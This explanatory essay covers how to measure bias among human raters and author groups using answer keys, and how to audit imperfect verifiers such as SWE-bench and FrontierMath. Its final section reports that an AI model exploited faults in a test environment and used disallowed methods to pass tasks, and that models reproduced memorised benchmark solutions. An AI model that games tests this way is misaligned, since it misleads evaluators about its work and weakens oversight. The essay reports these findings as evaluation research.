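A group's average rating reflects both how well its members tell correct outputs from wrong ones and how readily they approve outputs in general. With an answer key, a researcher can measure the two separately.

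Suppose two groups of raters judge the same 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs. Group A approves 90 of the correct ones and 30 of the wrong ones. Group B approves 80 and 20. Group A's approval rate is 10 points higher, but both groups make the right decision on 160 of the 200 outputs.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions under uncertainty, separately measures how well a rater distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones and how lenient the rater is. It assumes that every output gives the rater an impression of quality, and that impressions of correct and incorrect outputs form two overlapping normal curves of equal width, with a higher average for correct outputs. The rater approves any output whose impression exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A rater with a sensitivity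 of zero is guessing. The threshold is measured from the midpoint between the centres, so zero is neutral, negative values are lenient and positive values are strict.

Both can be calculated from the true and false acceptance rates:

sensitivity = z(true acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(true acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. It is −0.842 for 20%, −0.524 for 30%, 0 for 50%, 0.842 for 80% and 1.282 for 90%. Group A's sensitivity is therefore 1.282 + 0.524 = 1.81, and its threshold is −½ × (1.282 − 0.524) = −0.38.

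| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True acceptance rate | 90% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 20% |
| Overall approval | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 1.81 | 1.68 |
| Threshold | −0.38 | 0.00 |

The groups have similar sensitivity, but A is more lenient. If A kept its sensitivity and adopted B's neutral threshold, it would approve about 82 correct outputs and 18 wrong ones. Its approval rate would fall to 50%, the same as B's, so leniency accounts for the whole gap in approval. If we treat each group's decisions as independent, the difference in threshold has a standard error of about 0.15 and is unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.12 difference in sensitivity has a standard error of about 0.30, so it could easily be due to chance.

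Groups with equal approval rates can still differ in a more serious way. A third group that approved 70 correct and 30 wrong outputs would have the same approval rate and neutral threshold as B, but its sensitivity would be only 1.05 and it would be right 70% of the time. Someone who looked only at average ratings would conclude that this group and B were interchangeable and that only A differed.

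Accuracy can mislead too, because it depends on how many of the outputs are wrong. If 10% are wrong, group A is right 88% of the time and group B 80%. If 90% are wrong, A is right 72% of the time and B still 80%, although neither group has changed its behaviour. A report that one group of raters is more accurate than another should therefore give the mix of correct and wrong outputs, or preferably each group's acceptance rates for correct and for wrong outputs.

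Researchers should also calculate sensitivity for each rater before averaging over a group, because a group whose members vary widely in strictness can look less skilled than it is. For example, if two raters each have a sensitivity of 2, but one is very lenient (a threshold of −1) and the other very strict (a threshold of 1), pooling their decisions gives a true acceptance rate of 74% and a false acceptance rate of 26%, which implies a sensitivity of only 1.28.

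Whether A's leniency is a bias depends on the task. Approving a wrong medical answer may do more harm than rejecting a correct one, in which case even B is too lenient. For brainstorming ideas, A's threshold may be better. If the instructions don't state how much harm each kind of mistake does, the groups may differ only because they guessed differently. Once the designer has set a standard, they can also use the known items to correct the two groups' other ratings.

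### An answer key that the raters did not see

POPQUORN includes a task with an answer key, in which 459 Americans read passages and highlighted the answers to questions. Scores still differed between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those who had finished only high school, and people aged 50 to 54 scored 0.12 higher than those aged 18 to 25. Women scored 0.03 lower than men. Black, Hispanic and White participants scored between 0.06 and 0.15 lower than Asian participants.

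These scores measure overlap with the key's exact wording as well as understanding. Pei and Jurgens found that participants often highlighted the right answer along with some extra words, which lowers the score. A group could score lower partly because its members highlight longer phrases. The key was also sometimes wrong. Of 50 questions with less than perfect scores that Pei and Jurgens examined, 8 had correct answers from participants and an incorrect key. The task is also only a partial guide to rating AI, since participants were finding answers themselves.

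*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to an AI rater's work. In the study, 2,784 Americans checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a claim about it, such as a company's emissions for a given year and category, and the annotator decided whether the claim was correct. The researchers had prepared the claims themselves, basing the errors on the kinds of mistake that language models make, so that they could control where the errors occurred. Experts had established the correct figures in an earlier project.

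Each annotator checked ten tables. The researchers made the first three claims all correct or all wrong, depending on the condition, to test whether an early impression of the AI would affect later decisions. Only the last seven claims counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong. The researchers also randomly varied whether annotators who rejected a claim had to enter the right figure, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus on top of the basic payment of £1.95.

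Annotators caught some kinds of error far more often than others:

| Error in the AI's claim | Share of annotators who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped figure | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

These items were hard to judge even though they had definite right answers. The rules were on every screen, but applying them required some understanding of emissions accounting. Annotators did even worse on one correct claim, which only 21% accepted, because recognising that it was correct required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

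The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy. It may have been too small or seemed out of reach, but Beck and colleagues also suggest that annotators were already trying hard and that the task's difficulty limited their accuracy. A bonus can't help an annotator who doesn't know the accounting rules. The early claims had no clear effect either.

Annotators who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer claims. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in the adjusted analysis. In signal detection terms, the extra work made people more lenient without making them detectably worse at the task. Groups of raters could differ in leniency for the same reason, for instance if one group is paid less for its time or works on phones, where typing a correction takes more effort.

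### Demographics and attitudes to AI

The demographic differences in Beck and colleagues' experiment follow no single pattern. Men were more accurate than women and rejected fewer correct claims. Black annotators were less accurate than Asian American annotators and missed more errors. White annotators also missed more errors than Asian Americans did, but their overall accuracy was not significantly different, which would make sense if they were mainly more lenient. Annotators over 35 caught more errors than younger ones, though only those aged 35 to 54 were significantly more accurate overall.

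Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance in the study. A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators had answered six questions about AI and automation in a seemingly unrelated survey. Those who viewed AI favourably approved more wrong claims and were less accurate, although sceptics rejected more correct claims. The relationship remained after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

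Part of the sceptics' advantage may come from the mix of claims. Four of the seven that counted were wrong, so rejecting every claim would have scored 57% and approving every claim 43%. In a workplace where the AI is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion would mostly lead people to reject correct figures, and could make the sceptics the less accurate group. Since they rejected more of both the correct and the incorrect claims, at least part of the difference seems to come from a stricter threshold for approval. Reporting sensitivity for each attitude group would show whether sceptics are also better at telling right from wrong.

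The survey covered only 44% of the annotators, and attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between annotators may explain the finding. For example, people who distrust AI may also have more experience with company accounts. The finding is still a good reason to measure attitudes directly, because a team made up entirely of AI enthusiasts could be balanced by age, sex and ethnicity and still approve too many mistakes.

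The annotators did not see the experts' figures while making their decisions. The experiment therefore shows what a researcher can learn about raters from an answer key, but not whether seeing the correct figures would have reduced the differences between groups.

### Other explanations for a gap between groups

If one ethnic group in a sample has fewer graduates, a difference that comes from schooling will look like a difference between ethnic groups. POPQUORN's analysis adjusted for education, and the differences by race remained. Beck and colleagues adjusted for sex, ethnicity and age but not education, so schooling could explain some of the differences they found. Even adjusting for degrees doesn't fully account for schooling, because two people with the same degree may have gone to very different schools.

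Familiarity with the task may matter more than general education. An accountant would probably recognise the emissions rules whatever her age or ethnicity, so a group with more accountants would appear more skilled. A short test of relevant knowledge before the rating task could separate the effect of knowledge from that of demographic group. Beck and colleagues' annotators had also completed a median of 523 earlier tasks on Prolific, and differences in that experience could produce a gap between age groups that has nothing to do with age itself.

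Even when quotas match a sample's proportion of people over 55 to the national population's, people over 55 who do online tasks for money may differ from others their age. HUMAINE, PRISM, POPQUORN and the emissions experiment all recruited through Prolific, so any peculiarity of its older or minority participants could affect all four. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had recruited in different ways.

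Finally, the effect of one characteristic may depend on another. The main HUMAINE analysis adds separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics, which assumes that being over 55 has the same effect on Labour and Conservative voters. When Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using tie rates, combinations of characteristics accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation among groups, depending on the country and the pair of characteristics. Some combinations were too rare to measure well, such as Black supporters of Reform UK, who provided only 26 observations.

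A company that wants to know whether its rater groups are biased should give them all the same gold items, with plenty of correct and wrong outputs, and calculate each rater's sensitivity and threshold. The items should include different kinds of output, because a group may be lenient in general or only towards certain material. For example, white raters might mark down answers in African American English that are correct according to the key, but judge other answers as accurately as anyone else. An overall threshold would hide this difference, but comparing how often raters accept correct answers in each dialect would reveal it, provided that the key itself does not penalise the dialect.

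## What happens to bias against an author's group when performance is known

Most of the causal evidence on author-group bias comes from people judging other people's work, such as a child's story, a mathematics question or a surgical operation, so applying it to AI outputs is an inference. A chatbot's answer usually has no author whose race or gender could influence a rater. The evidence therefore applies most directly to work that people submit under their own names after using AI, such as code, reports and application essays.

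Performance information should reduce bias, because a rater who can't tell how good a piece of work is may rely on a stereotype about its author. Experiments with teachers and on a mathematics forum partly fit this account. Referrals to surgeons fit it less well, because doctors reacted differently to the same result depending on whether the surgeon was a man or a woman.

### A vague scale and a specific rubric

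Quinn (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, asked 1,549 American teachers to grade a second-grader's account of his weekend. He explains in *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, an article for Education Next, that each teacher saw one of two versions, chosen at random, which differed only in the name of the boy's brother. The name Dashawn suggested that the author was Black, and Connor suggested that he was white.

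Teachers first rated the writing on a seven-step scale from far below to far above grade level, with no guidance on what to consider. They then graded it again using a four-step rubric that asked only how well the writer recounted an event. About 35% of those who read the Connor version rated it at grade level or above, compared with about 30% for the Dashawn version, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. On the rubric, about 37% of each group said the writer had recounted an event with at least some detail.

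The rubric result is less conclusive than it looks. If equal numbers of teachers read each version, a rough calculation gives a margin of error of nearly 5 points on each gap. The gap on the vague scale is therefore barely distinguishable from zero, and the experiment could have missed a gap almost as large under the rubric.

The two scales also differed in more than clarity. Quinn acknowledges that the number of steps may have mattered. Every teacher used the vague scale first, so the first grade may have influenced the second. The rubric was also narrower, so a teacher who thought less of Dashawn's brother's spelling or creativity could not record that on it. Teachers may have graded more fairly with the rubric, or it may have left out the qualities they judged unfairly.

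Quinn also measured the teachers' racial attitudes, using a test of how quickly they associated faces with words about competence and a direct question about how warmly they felt towards each group. Neither measure predicted who graded the two versions differently. Only 675 teachers had valid scores on the speed test, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the experiment doesn't support using an attitude test to screen out biased raters.

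A rubric limits what teachers consider, but they still had to decide how well the boy told his story, so it is not a verified outcome. To learn what happens when work has a right answer, we need a setting where the same people judge work with and without one.

### Questions, answers and reputations

Mathematics Stack Exchange is a public forum where users vote on questions and answers. Answers are easier to judge than questions, because a good answer is a correct one, while a good question might be interesting, useful or well researched. In *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019) used this difference to test whether a user's gender affects votes less when quality is easier to judge.

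They posted 140 answers from new accounts, half with women's names and half with men's. They also wrote 280 original questions and randomly assigned them to accounts with a man's or a woman's name. Half of these accounts were new. Research assistants had built up the other half by posting until each had at least 100 reputation points, which put it in the top quarter of users. The researchers then reassigned the names on these established accounts at random, so that neither sex had needed better posts to earn its reputation. After seven days, they counted upvotes minus downvotes:

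| Post | Average net votes under a woman's name | Average net votes under a man's name |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from a new account | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Question from a new account | 0.88 | 1.46 |
| Question from an established account | 1.38 | 0.76 |

Both differences for questions are statistically significant, but the difference for answers is not. The estimate for answers is precise enough to rule out a male advantage close to as large as the one for questions from new accounts. For new accounts, 56% of questions under women's names received at least one upvote, compared with about 73% of those under men's names.

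Bohren and colleagues argue that this pattern points to beliefs about ability. People who dislike rewarding women would withhold votes from their answers too, while people who doubt women's ability would rely on that doubt less once they could tell from the mathematics whether an answer was right. Questions and answers differ in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect. But the same people probably voted on both, since those who voted on the experimental posts cast about half of all their votes on questions and half on answers.

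The voters had no answer key, but they could check an answer themselves if they knew enough mathematics. The finding is therefore encouraging for tasks such as code review, where a competent rater can see whether the work is right. It is weaker evidence about raters who have to trust an outcome they can't check.

The results for established accounts are harder to interpret, because a good reputation gave women an advantage instead of making the names irrelevant. Bohren and colleagues attribute this to voters who know that others underrate women. These voters assume that a woman with 150 points has asked better questions than a man with 150. That may be a sensible inference on the real forum, but it was wrong in the experiment because the researchers had shuffled the names.

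Reputation also comes from other users' votes, so any bias in those votes becomes part of the reputation. The same would happen if a company showed its code reviewers each programmer's average rating from earlier reviews. Showing the number of the programmer's past submissions that passed an independent test suite would avoid that problem, provided that all programmers had received comparable tasks.

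Authors can also react to the bias they expect. *Gender Reveals in the Labor Market* studied how strongly doctors in an online health care market signalled their gender. It found evidence of discrimination against women in male-dominated fields and against men in female-dominated ones. Men and women differed in how they signalled gender, but this difference shrank as reviews accumulated. A study that compares only people whose gender is obvious could therefore underestimate the bias, because the people it would hurt most may have hidden their gender.

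### Generous ratings of a measured result

A rater who knows how someone performed may still choose not to report it accurately. Kusterer and Sliwka (2024) tested this in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, using online workers who typed out text from hard-to-read images. Rilke and Sliwka (2026) describe two versions of the experiment in *When Algorithms Rate Performance* and compare the human ratings with those of a language model, GPT-5-mini.

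Each worker had 100 images, spread over ten pages. A supervisor saw the worker's score on one random page and the average for all workers, 42.5%. The supervisor then rated the worker from 0 to 100, and the rating was supposed to match the worker's percentage over all ten pages. Some supervisors also knew that the rating would set the worker's pay, at one dollar plus two cents per point.

For the same observed score, supervisors who knew about the bonus gave ratings 9.7 points higher, which was worth about 19 cents to the worker. GPT-5-mini received the same information, but its ratings did not change when the instructions mentioned the bonus.

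The model's ratings also show how a careful rater should use limited evidence. They closely followed the formula

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × observed score.

The formula gives the worker's score on the observed page a weight of 52.5% and the overall average of 42.5 a weight of 47.5%, since 20.2 is 47.5% of 42.5. A worker who scored 80% on the page would get a rating of about 62. Pulling the rating toward the average is sensible because a page of ten images may be unusually easy or the worker may have been lucky, and the formula is close to the best prediction from the data.

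A stereotype can affect a rating through the same arithmetic, even if the rater has no ill will. Suppose a rater believes that men average 45% on this task and women 40%, and uses those figures in place of the overall average. A man and a woman with identical pages would then get ratings 2.4 points apart. If the rater saw all ten pages, they would know each worker's true percentage and have no reason to use the group average, so this gap should disappear.

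Generosity may not disappear in the same way, because a rater can know the exact percentage and still give a higher rating. If raters are more generous to people like themselves, their ratings will show author-group bias even with perfect information. The experiment shows that raters can have an objective signal and still rate inaccurately, but its findings concern leniency in general and give no direct evidence of this group bias.

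According to the AEA RCT Registry, paying supervisors for accuracy reduced their leniency, and giving them more detailed performance information made their ratings more informative. Supervisors who cared more about others rated more carefully and accurately, and were not consistently more lenient when pay was at stake.

The model's good results depended on the kind of task. When Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to sort S&P 500 chief executives into fifths by performance, one at a time, it placed only 0.2% of them in the bottom fifth. Replacing human raters with a model therefore doesn't guarantee less lenient ratings when there is no measured result to work from.

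### The same surgical outcome, for men and women

Sarsons (2017), in *Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market*, studied what doctors do after they refer a patient to a surgeon and learn how the operation went. The number of patients a doctor later refers to that surgeon indicates the doctor's opinion of the surgeon. Sarsons used a 20% sample of 2008 to 2012 claims from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people.

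She matched male and female surgeons who performed the same or very similar procedures on similar patients, and who had similar experience and a similar history with the referring doctor. A bad outcome was a death within seven days. A good outcome was a patient among the riskiest 1% who neither died nor returned to hospital within 30 days. The main results concern doctors who had only recently begun referring to the surgeon:

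| Outcome | Change in referrals per quarter to a male surgeon | Change in referrals per quarter to a female surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Patient died | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| High-risk patient did unexpectedly well | +0.60 | +0.35 |

Before a death, male and female surgeons each received about 0.65 referrals per quarter from the referring doctor, so women lost about a third of theirs. Referrals in these new relationships were growing anyway, so the small increase for men is consistent with doctors reacting to the death. Compared with similar surgeons whose patients survived, men received 0.22 fewer referrals per quarter and women 0.6 fewer.

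Sarsons could not assign surgeons to patients at random, so other explanations need checking. If men received sicker patients, for example, a death would be weaker evidence about their skill. She matched on patients' estimated risk, and calculates that any hidden difference would have to be large enough to move a patient from the lowest tenth of risk to about the seventh tenth to explain the result. Women who had lost a patient were also slightly less likely than men to lose another, so a death did not predict worse later outcomes for women than for men.

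Doctors outside the referring doctor's practice kept sending patients to female surgeons after a death, which suggests that the women were not turning patients down. The data can't show this directly because they include only referrals that the surgeon accepted. The referring doctors also became less willing to try other women. The share of their new referral relationships that went to other women in the same specialty fell by 53%. A death under a male surgeon had no such effect on referrals to other men.

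This is strong evidence that the doctors treated the same outcome differently for men and women, but it doesn't show why. A patient can die despite excellent surgery, so the doctor has to decide how much to blame the surgeon. Sarsons suggests that doctors explain surprising results with stereotypes, attributing a woman's failure to lack of skill and her success to luck. She can't tell whether they do this or reason consistently from wrong beliefs about how skill varies among men and women. On her measure, based on deaths relative to patients' risk, women's average ability was slightly higher than men's.

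The difference shrank as doctors gained more experience with a particular surgeon. It disappeared when a woman had performed about 22 successful operations for the referring doctor in the previous year. Verified outcomes can therefore eventually correct a mistaken opinion, but a surgeon who loses referrals after one death may never get enough patients to show that the opinion was mistaken.

### Comparing gaps in ratings and results

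An organisation's ratings can be biased even when they show the same gap between groups as an objective measure, partly because earlier bias may have shaped that measure. If men score 0.3 standard deviations higher than women on both, for example, the organisation can't conclude that its ratings are fair. In Sarsons's study, female surgeons received lower-risk patients after a patient died, while male surgeons saw no significant change. Later death rates would then reflect the referring doctors' choices as well as the surgeons' skill.

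Noise in the ratings also reduces the gap that fair ratings should show. Suppose the true gap between the groups is 0.3 standard deviations of quality, but only half the variation in ratings reflects quality. The random half spreads the ratings out without moving the groups' averages apart, so fair ratings should show a gap of only about 0.21 standard deviations of the ratings. If they show 0.3, something other than quality accounts for the remaining 0.09.

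Equal approval rates can hide bias against authors, just as they can hide differences in skill between groups of raters. Imagine that men and women each submit 100 working programs and 100 broken ones:

| | Programs by men | Programs by women |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs approved | 90 | 80 |
| Broken programs approved | 10 | 20 |
| All programs approved | 50% | 50% |

Women's working programs are twice as likely to be rejected as men's, but the organisation will notice only if it looks at working and broken programs separately. Even then, if the tests don't cover everything reviewers should consider, the difference may reflect a real difference in something else, such as how easy the code is to maintain. The organisation can rule this out by randomly changing the author's name on identical code.

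### When AI did part of the work

AI assistance makes a result harder to attribute. If a programmer's code passes its tests, a reviewer may credit the programmer's skill or the tool. A stereotype could influence that choice, just as it could influence the doctor's choice between skill and luck.

A simple calculation shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a skilled programmer passes a test 90% of the time and an unskilled one 60% of the time, and that tests are independent. A reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that a certain man is skilled but only a 50% chance for a certain woman. Both then pass ten tests. If the reviewer suspects that the woman leaned on an AI tool, though, her passes will look less impressive. The last row assumes that the reviewer thinks an unskilled woman with such a tool would pass 80% of the time:

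| Programmer | Reviewer's initial belief that the programmer is skilled | Assumed pass rate if unskilled | Belief after ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 70% | 60% | 99% |
| Woman, with passes read the same way | 50% | 60% | 98% |
| Woman, with passes credited partly to AI | 50% | 80% | 76% |

Ten passes nearly eliminate a 20-point difference in initial opinion if the reviewer reads the man's and the woman's results the same way, but the gap grows slightly, to 23 points, if the reviewer discounts the woman's passes. A gap would still appear if the reviewer had given both authors a 50% chance at first, because the man would reach 98% after the same ten passes. Some discount would be reasonable if the woman had used more AI help, but applying it because of her name would be author-group bias.

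An experiment could test for this by showing reviewers identical code and randomly varying the author's name, whether reviewers are told that the author used AI, and whether they see the test results. If showing the results shrinks the gap in ratings between names, reviewers are relying on the results in place of the stereotype. If the gap shrinks only when reviewers aren't told about AI use, they are probably giving the tool more of the credit for one group's work than for the other's. Reviewers should rate the code and the programmer separately, because AI use can be relevant to judging someone's skill without making working code any worse.

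A company that only needs to rate the code can hide the author's name. A company that also has to judge the programmer should decide beforehand how much credit to give for passing a test with and without AI assistance, and apply the same rule to everyone.

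## Choosing a verifier and finding out whether it can be trusted

Test suites, answer keys and official records all contain mistakes, and researchers who assume they are correct will count some of those mistakes as rater errors. Before relying on a verifier, the designer should ask whether it measures what the raters are judging, how often it passes bad work and fails good work, whether the AI system can influence the result, and whether it makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. The question of what it measures comes first because nobody can count a verifier's mistakes before deciding what it should measure.

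### Does it measure what the raters are judging?

Software tests are among the best verifiers, but they often cover only part of what a reviewer cares about. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes tests the model can't see. In a real project, the people who maintain the code can reject a change that passes every test.

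METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to make that decision for its study *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). "PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's code. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by AI models released in 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the tests.

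The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with an approval rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates were still 24.2 percentage points below test scores on average, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

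The adjustment is approximate. METR notes that maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes. If that made them more generous, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a programmer would normally revise the code after a maintainer's comments. Newer models may do better.

Of the changes that passed the tests, maintainers rejected some because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Passing a working change with poor style is correct if raters are judging whether the code works, but a false acceptance if they are judging whether it is ready to use.

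A smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), shows how much tests can leave out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand. None was ready to use:

| Problem found by reviewers | 4 solutions that passed the tests | 11 solutions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
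| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting faults | 75% | 73% |
| Other faults of code quality | 50% | 64% |

Four solutions are too few for precise percentages, but the pattern makes sense. Passing the tests was good evidence that the code worked but almost no evidence about anything else. METR estimated that the passing solutions needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work, on tasks that took people 1.3 hours from scratch.

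A rater who gives a working but undocumented program 3 out of 5 may therefore be right. The designer can ask raters separately whether the program works and compare only that answer with the test results. A rater's general impression can still influence that answer, but this approach avoids counting a fair opinion about documentation as an error.

### What a wrong verifier does to a perfect rater

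Even a verifier that measures the right thing makes mistakes. Suppose a perfect rater judges 100 programs, of which 50 work and 50 are broken, and the tests wrongly fail 5 of the working programs and pass 5 of the broken ones. The rater disagrees with the tests about those 10 programs, so she appears to be only 90% accurate. She also appears to approve 10% of the broken programs, although she approved none.

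If the rater's mistakes and the verifier's are independent, the general formula is

apparent accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e,

where a is the rater's true accuracy and e is the verifier's error rate. The second term covers outputs that both get wrong, which look like successes for the rater. Someone who is really 80% accurate appears to be 74% accurate, so the 20-point difference between her and the perfect rater shrinks to 16.

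Raters' mistakes often won't be independent of the verifier's. A rater who runs the verifier's tests and copies the results will appear to be 100% accurate, which is better than a perfect rater would appear, because a perfect rater would disagree with the verifier whenever it was wrong. A company that hires or pays raters according to their agreement with a flawed verifier will favour people who make the same mistakes as the verifier.

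The distortion is worse when most of the outputs are good:

| | 50 working, 50 broken | 90 working, 10 broken |
|---|---|---|
| Working programs that fail the tests | 5 | 9 |
| Broken programs that fail the tests | 45 | 9 |
| Perfect rater's apparent false acceptance rate | 10% | 50% |

In the last column, half of the programs that fail the tests actually work. The perfect rater approves those programs, so she appears to approve half of the bad code. As AI models improve and fewer of their outputs are wrong, a test error rate that once seemed tolerable can make careful raters look much too lenient.

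### How often do real verifiers make mistakes?

Three audits in 2026 found high error rates in well-known benchmarks, but each figure depends on which problems the auditors examined.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

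In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for requirements that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other faults.

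The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because problems that a strong model keeps failing are more likely to have unfair tests. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. OpenAI also looked at problems where models failed, which suited finding tests that reject good work but not tests that accept bad work. Those are more likely to be among the problems that models passed, which is where METR's maintainers looked.

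METR also had maintainers review failing changes for 27 problems, and they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, and a model's solution can be wrong even when the tests are unfair. With only 27 problems, the true share of problems where the tests rejected a valid change could also be as high as about 19%.

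OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited it too in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Only those tasks got a closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731), while engineers classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

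Those percentages assume that the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag were all sound. Checking a random sample of them would have tested this. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, reports an examination of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguous descriptions or overly strict tests. The post counts only faults that block good solutions, whereas OpenAI's reviewers also counted weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. Without the tasks faulted mainly for weak tests, OpenAI's share of faulty tasks falls to about 23% by the agents' count and 25% by the engineers'. The two audits therefore agree better than their headline figures suggest.

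Weak tests were also where the engineers and AI agents differed most. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. An incomplete solution that passes looks like an ordinary success, so it gives an auditor less reason to investigate than a solution that wrongly fails. Audits that rely on AI agents may therefore miss many false acceptances.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows that checking a random sample isn't enough if the reviewers miss errors. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that, after an AI-assisted review of the set, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of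 the original 350.

The first reviewers probably missed many errors, since the problems can take a specialist days to solve. The benchmark had grown since 2024, and the newer problems may have been worse, but they would have to be implausibly worse to explain the whole increase if the first reviewers had caught nearly everything. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar. A flawed answer key can therefore be accurate enough to rank models but too inaccurate to measure how many wrong answers a rater approves.

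### Auditing a verifier

An audit that covers both kinds of mistake needs one random sample of the outputs that passed and another of those that failed. Checking only a chosen subset can badly distort the estimate. Suppose 1,000 programs go through a test suite and reviewers then examine 100 from each pile:

| | Programs that passed | Programs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 800 | 200 |
| Reviewed | 100 | 100 |
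| Wrong results found by reviewers | 5 | 20 |
| Estimated wrong results in total | 40 | 40 |

About 760 of the programs that passed and 40 of those that failed really work, 800 in total. The tests therefore reject 40 of 800 working programs (5%) and accept 40 of 200 broken ones (20%). Someone who heard only that 95% of passing programs work might not realise that a fifth of the broken ones pass.

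Finding no mistakes in a small sample is weak reassurance. If reviewers check 60 randomly chosen passes and find no bad work, the true share of bad work among passes could still be nearly 5%. To be similarly confident that it is below 1%, they would have to check about 300 and find none.

### Can the AI system influence the result?

Error rates measured on ordinary work may not hold for an AI system that learns to exploit the verifier. METR (2026) encountered this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In some runs, the model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. METR detected such cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

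The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Scoring of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do and produces a figure well beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably.

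Cheating also distorts comparisons between raters and verifiers. When a program tricks the tests into passing it, a careful rater who notices and rejects the program is marked wrong, while a careless rater who approves it is marked right. Careful raters therefore appear less accurate as the system cheats more often.

Models can also pass a test because they have seen the answer. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original solution, or exact details of the description, for some SWE-bench Verified problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

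A copied solution is poor evidence of the model's ability, but it can still be correct code. A study that only measures whether raters recognise working code can therefore keep it, as long as the raters hadn't already seen the solution. If a program passes by tricking the tests, the designer has to remove it or correct its label.

Designers can reduce the risk by keeping tests and past solutions out of the system's reach and by reading a random sample of the runs that pass. Epoch AI uses a stricter procedure for a collection of unsolved mathematics problems, described in *About FrontierMath* (2026). When an automatic verifier accepts a solution, Epoch records this on the problem's page but adds it to the headline count only after a mathematician confirms it. Experts use their limited time to check solutions the verifier accepts, so they can catch false acceptances but not correct solutions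 that the verifier rejects.

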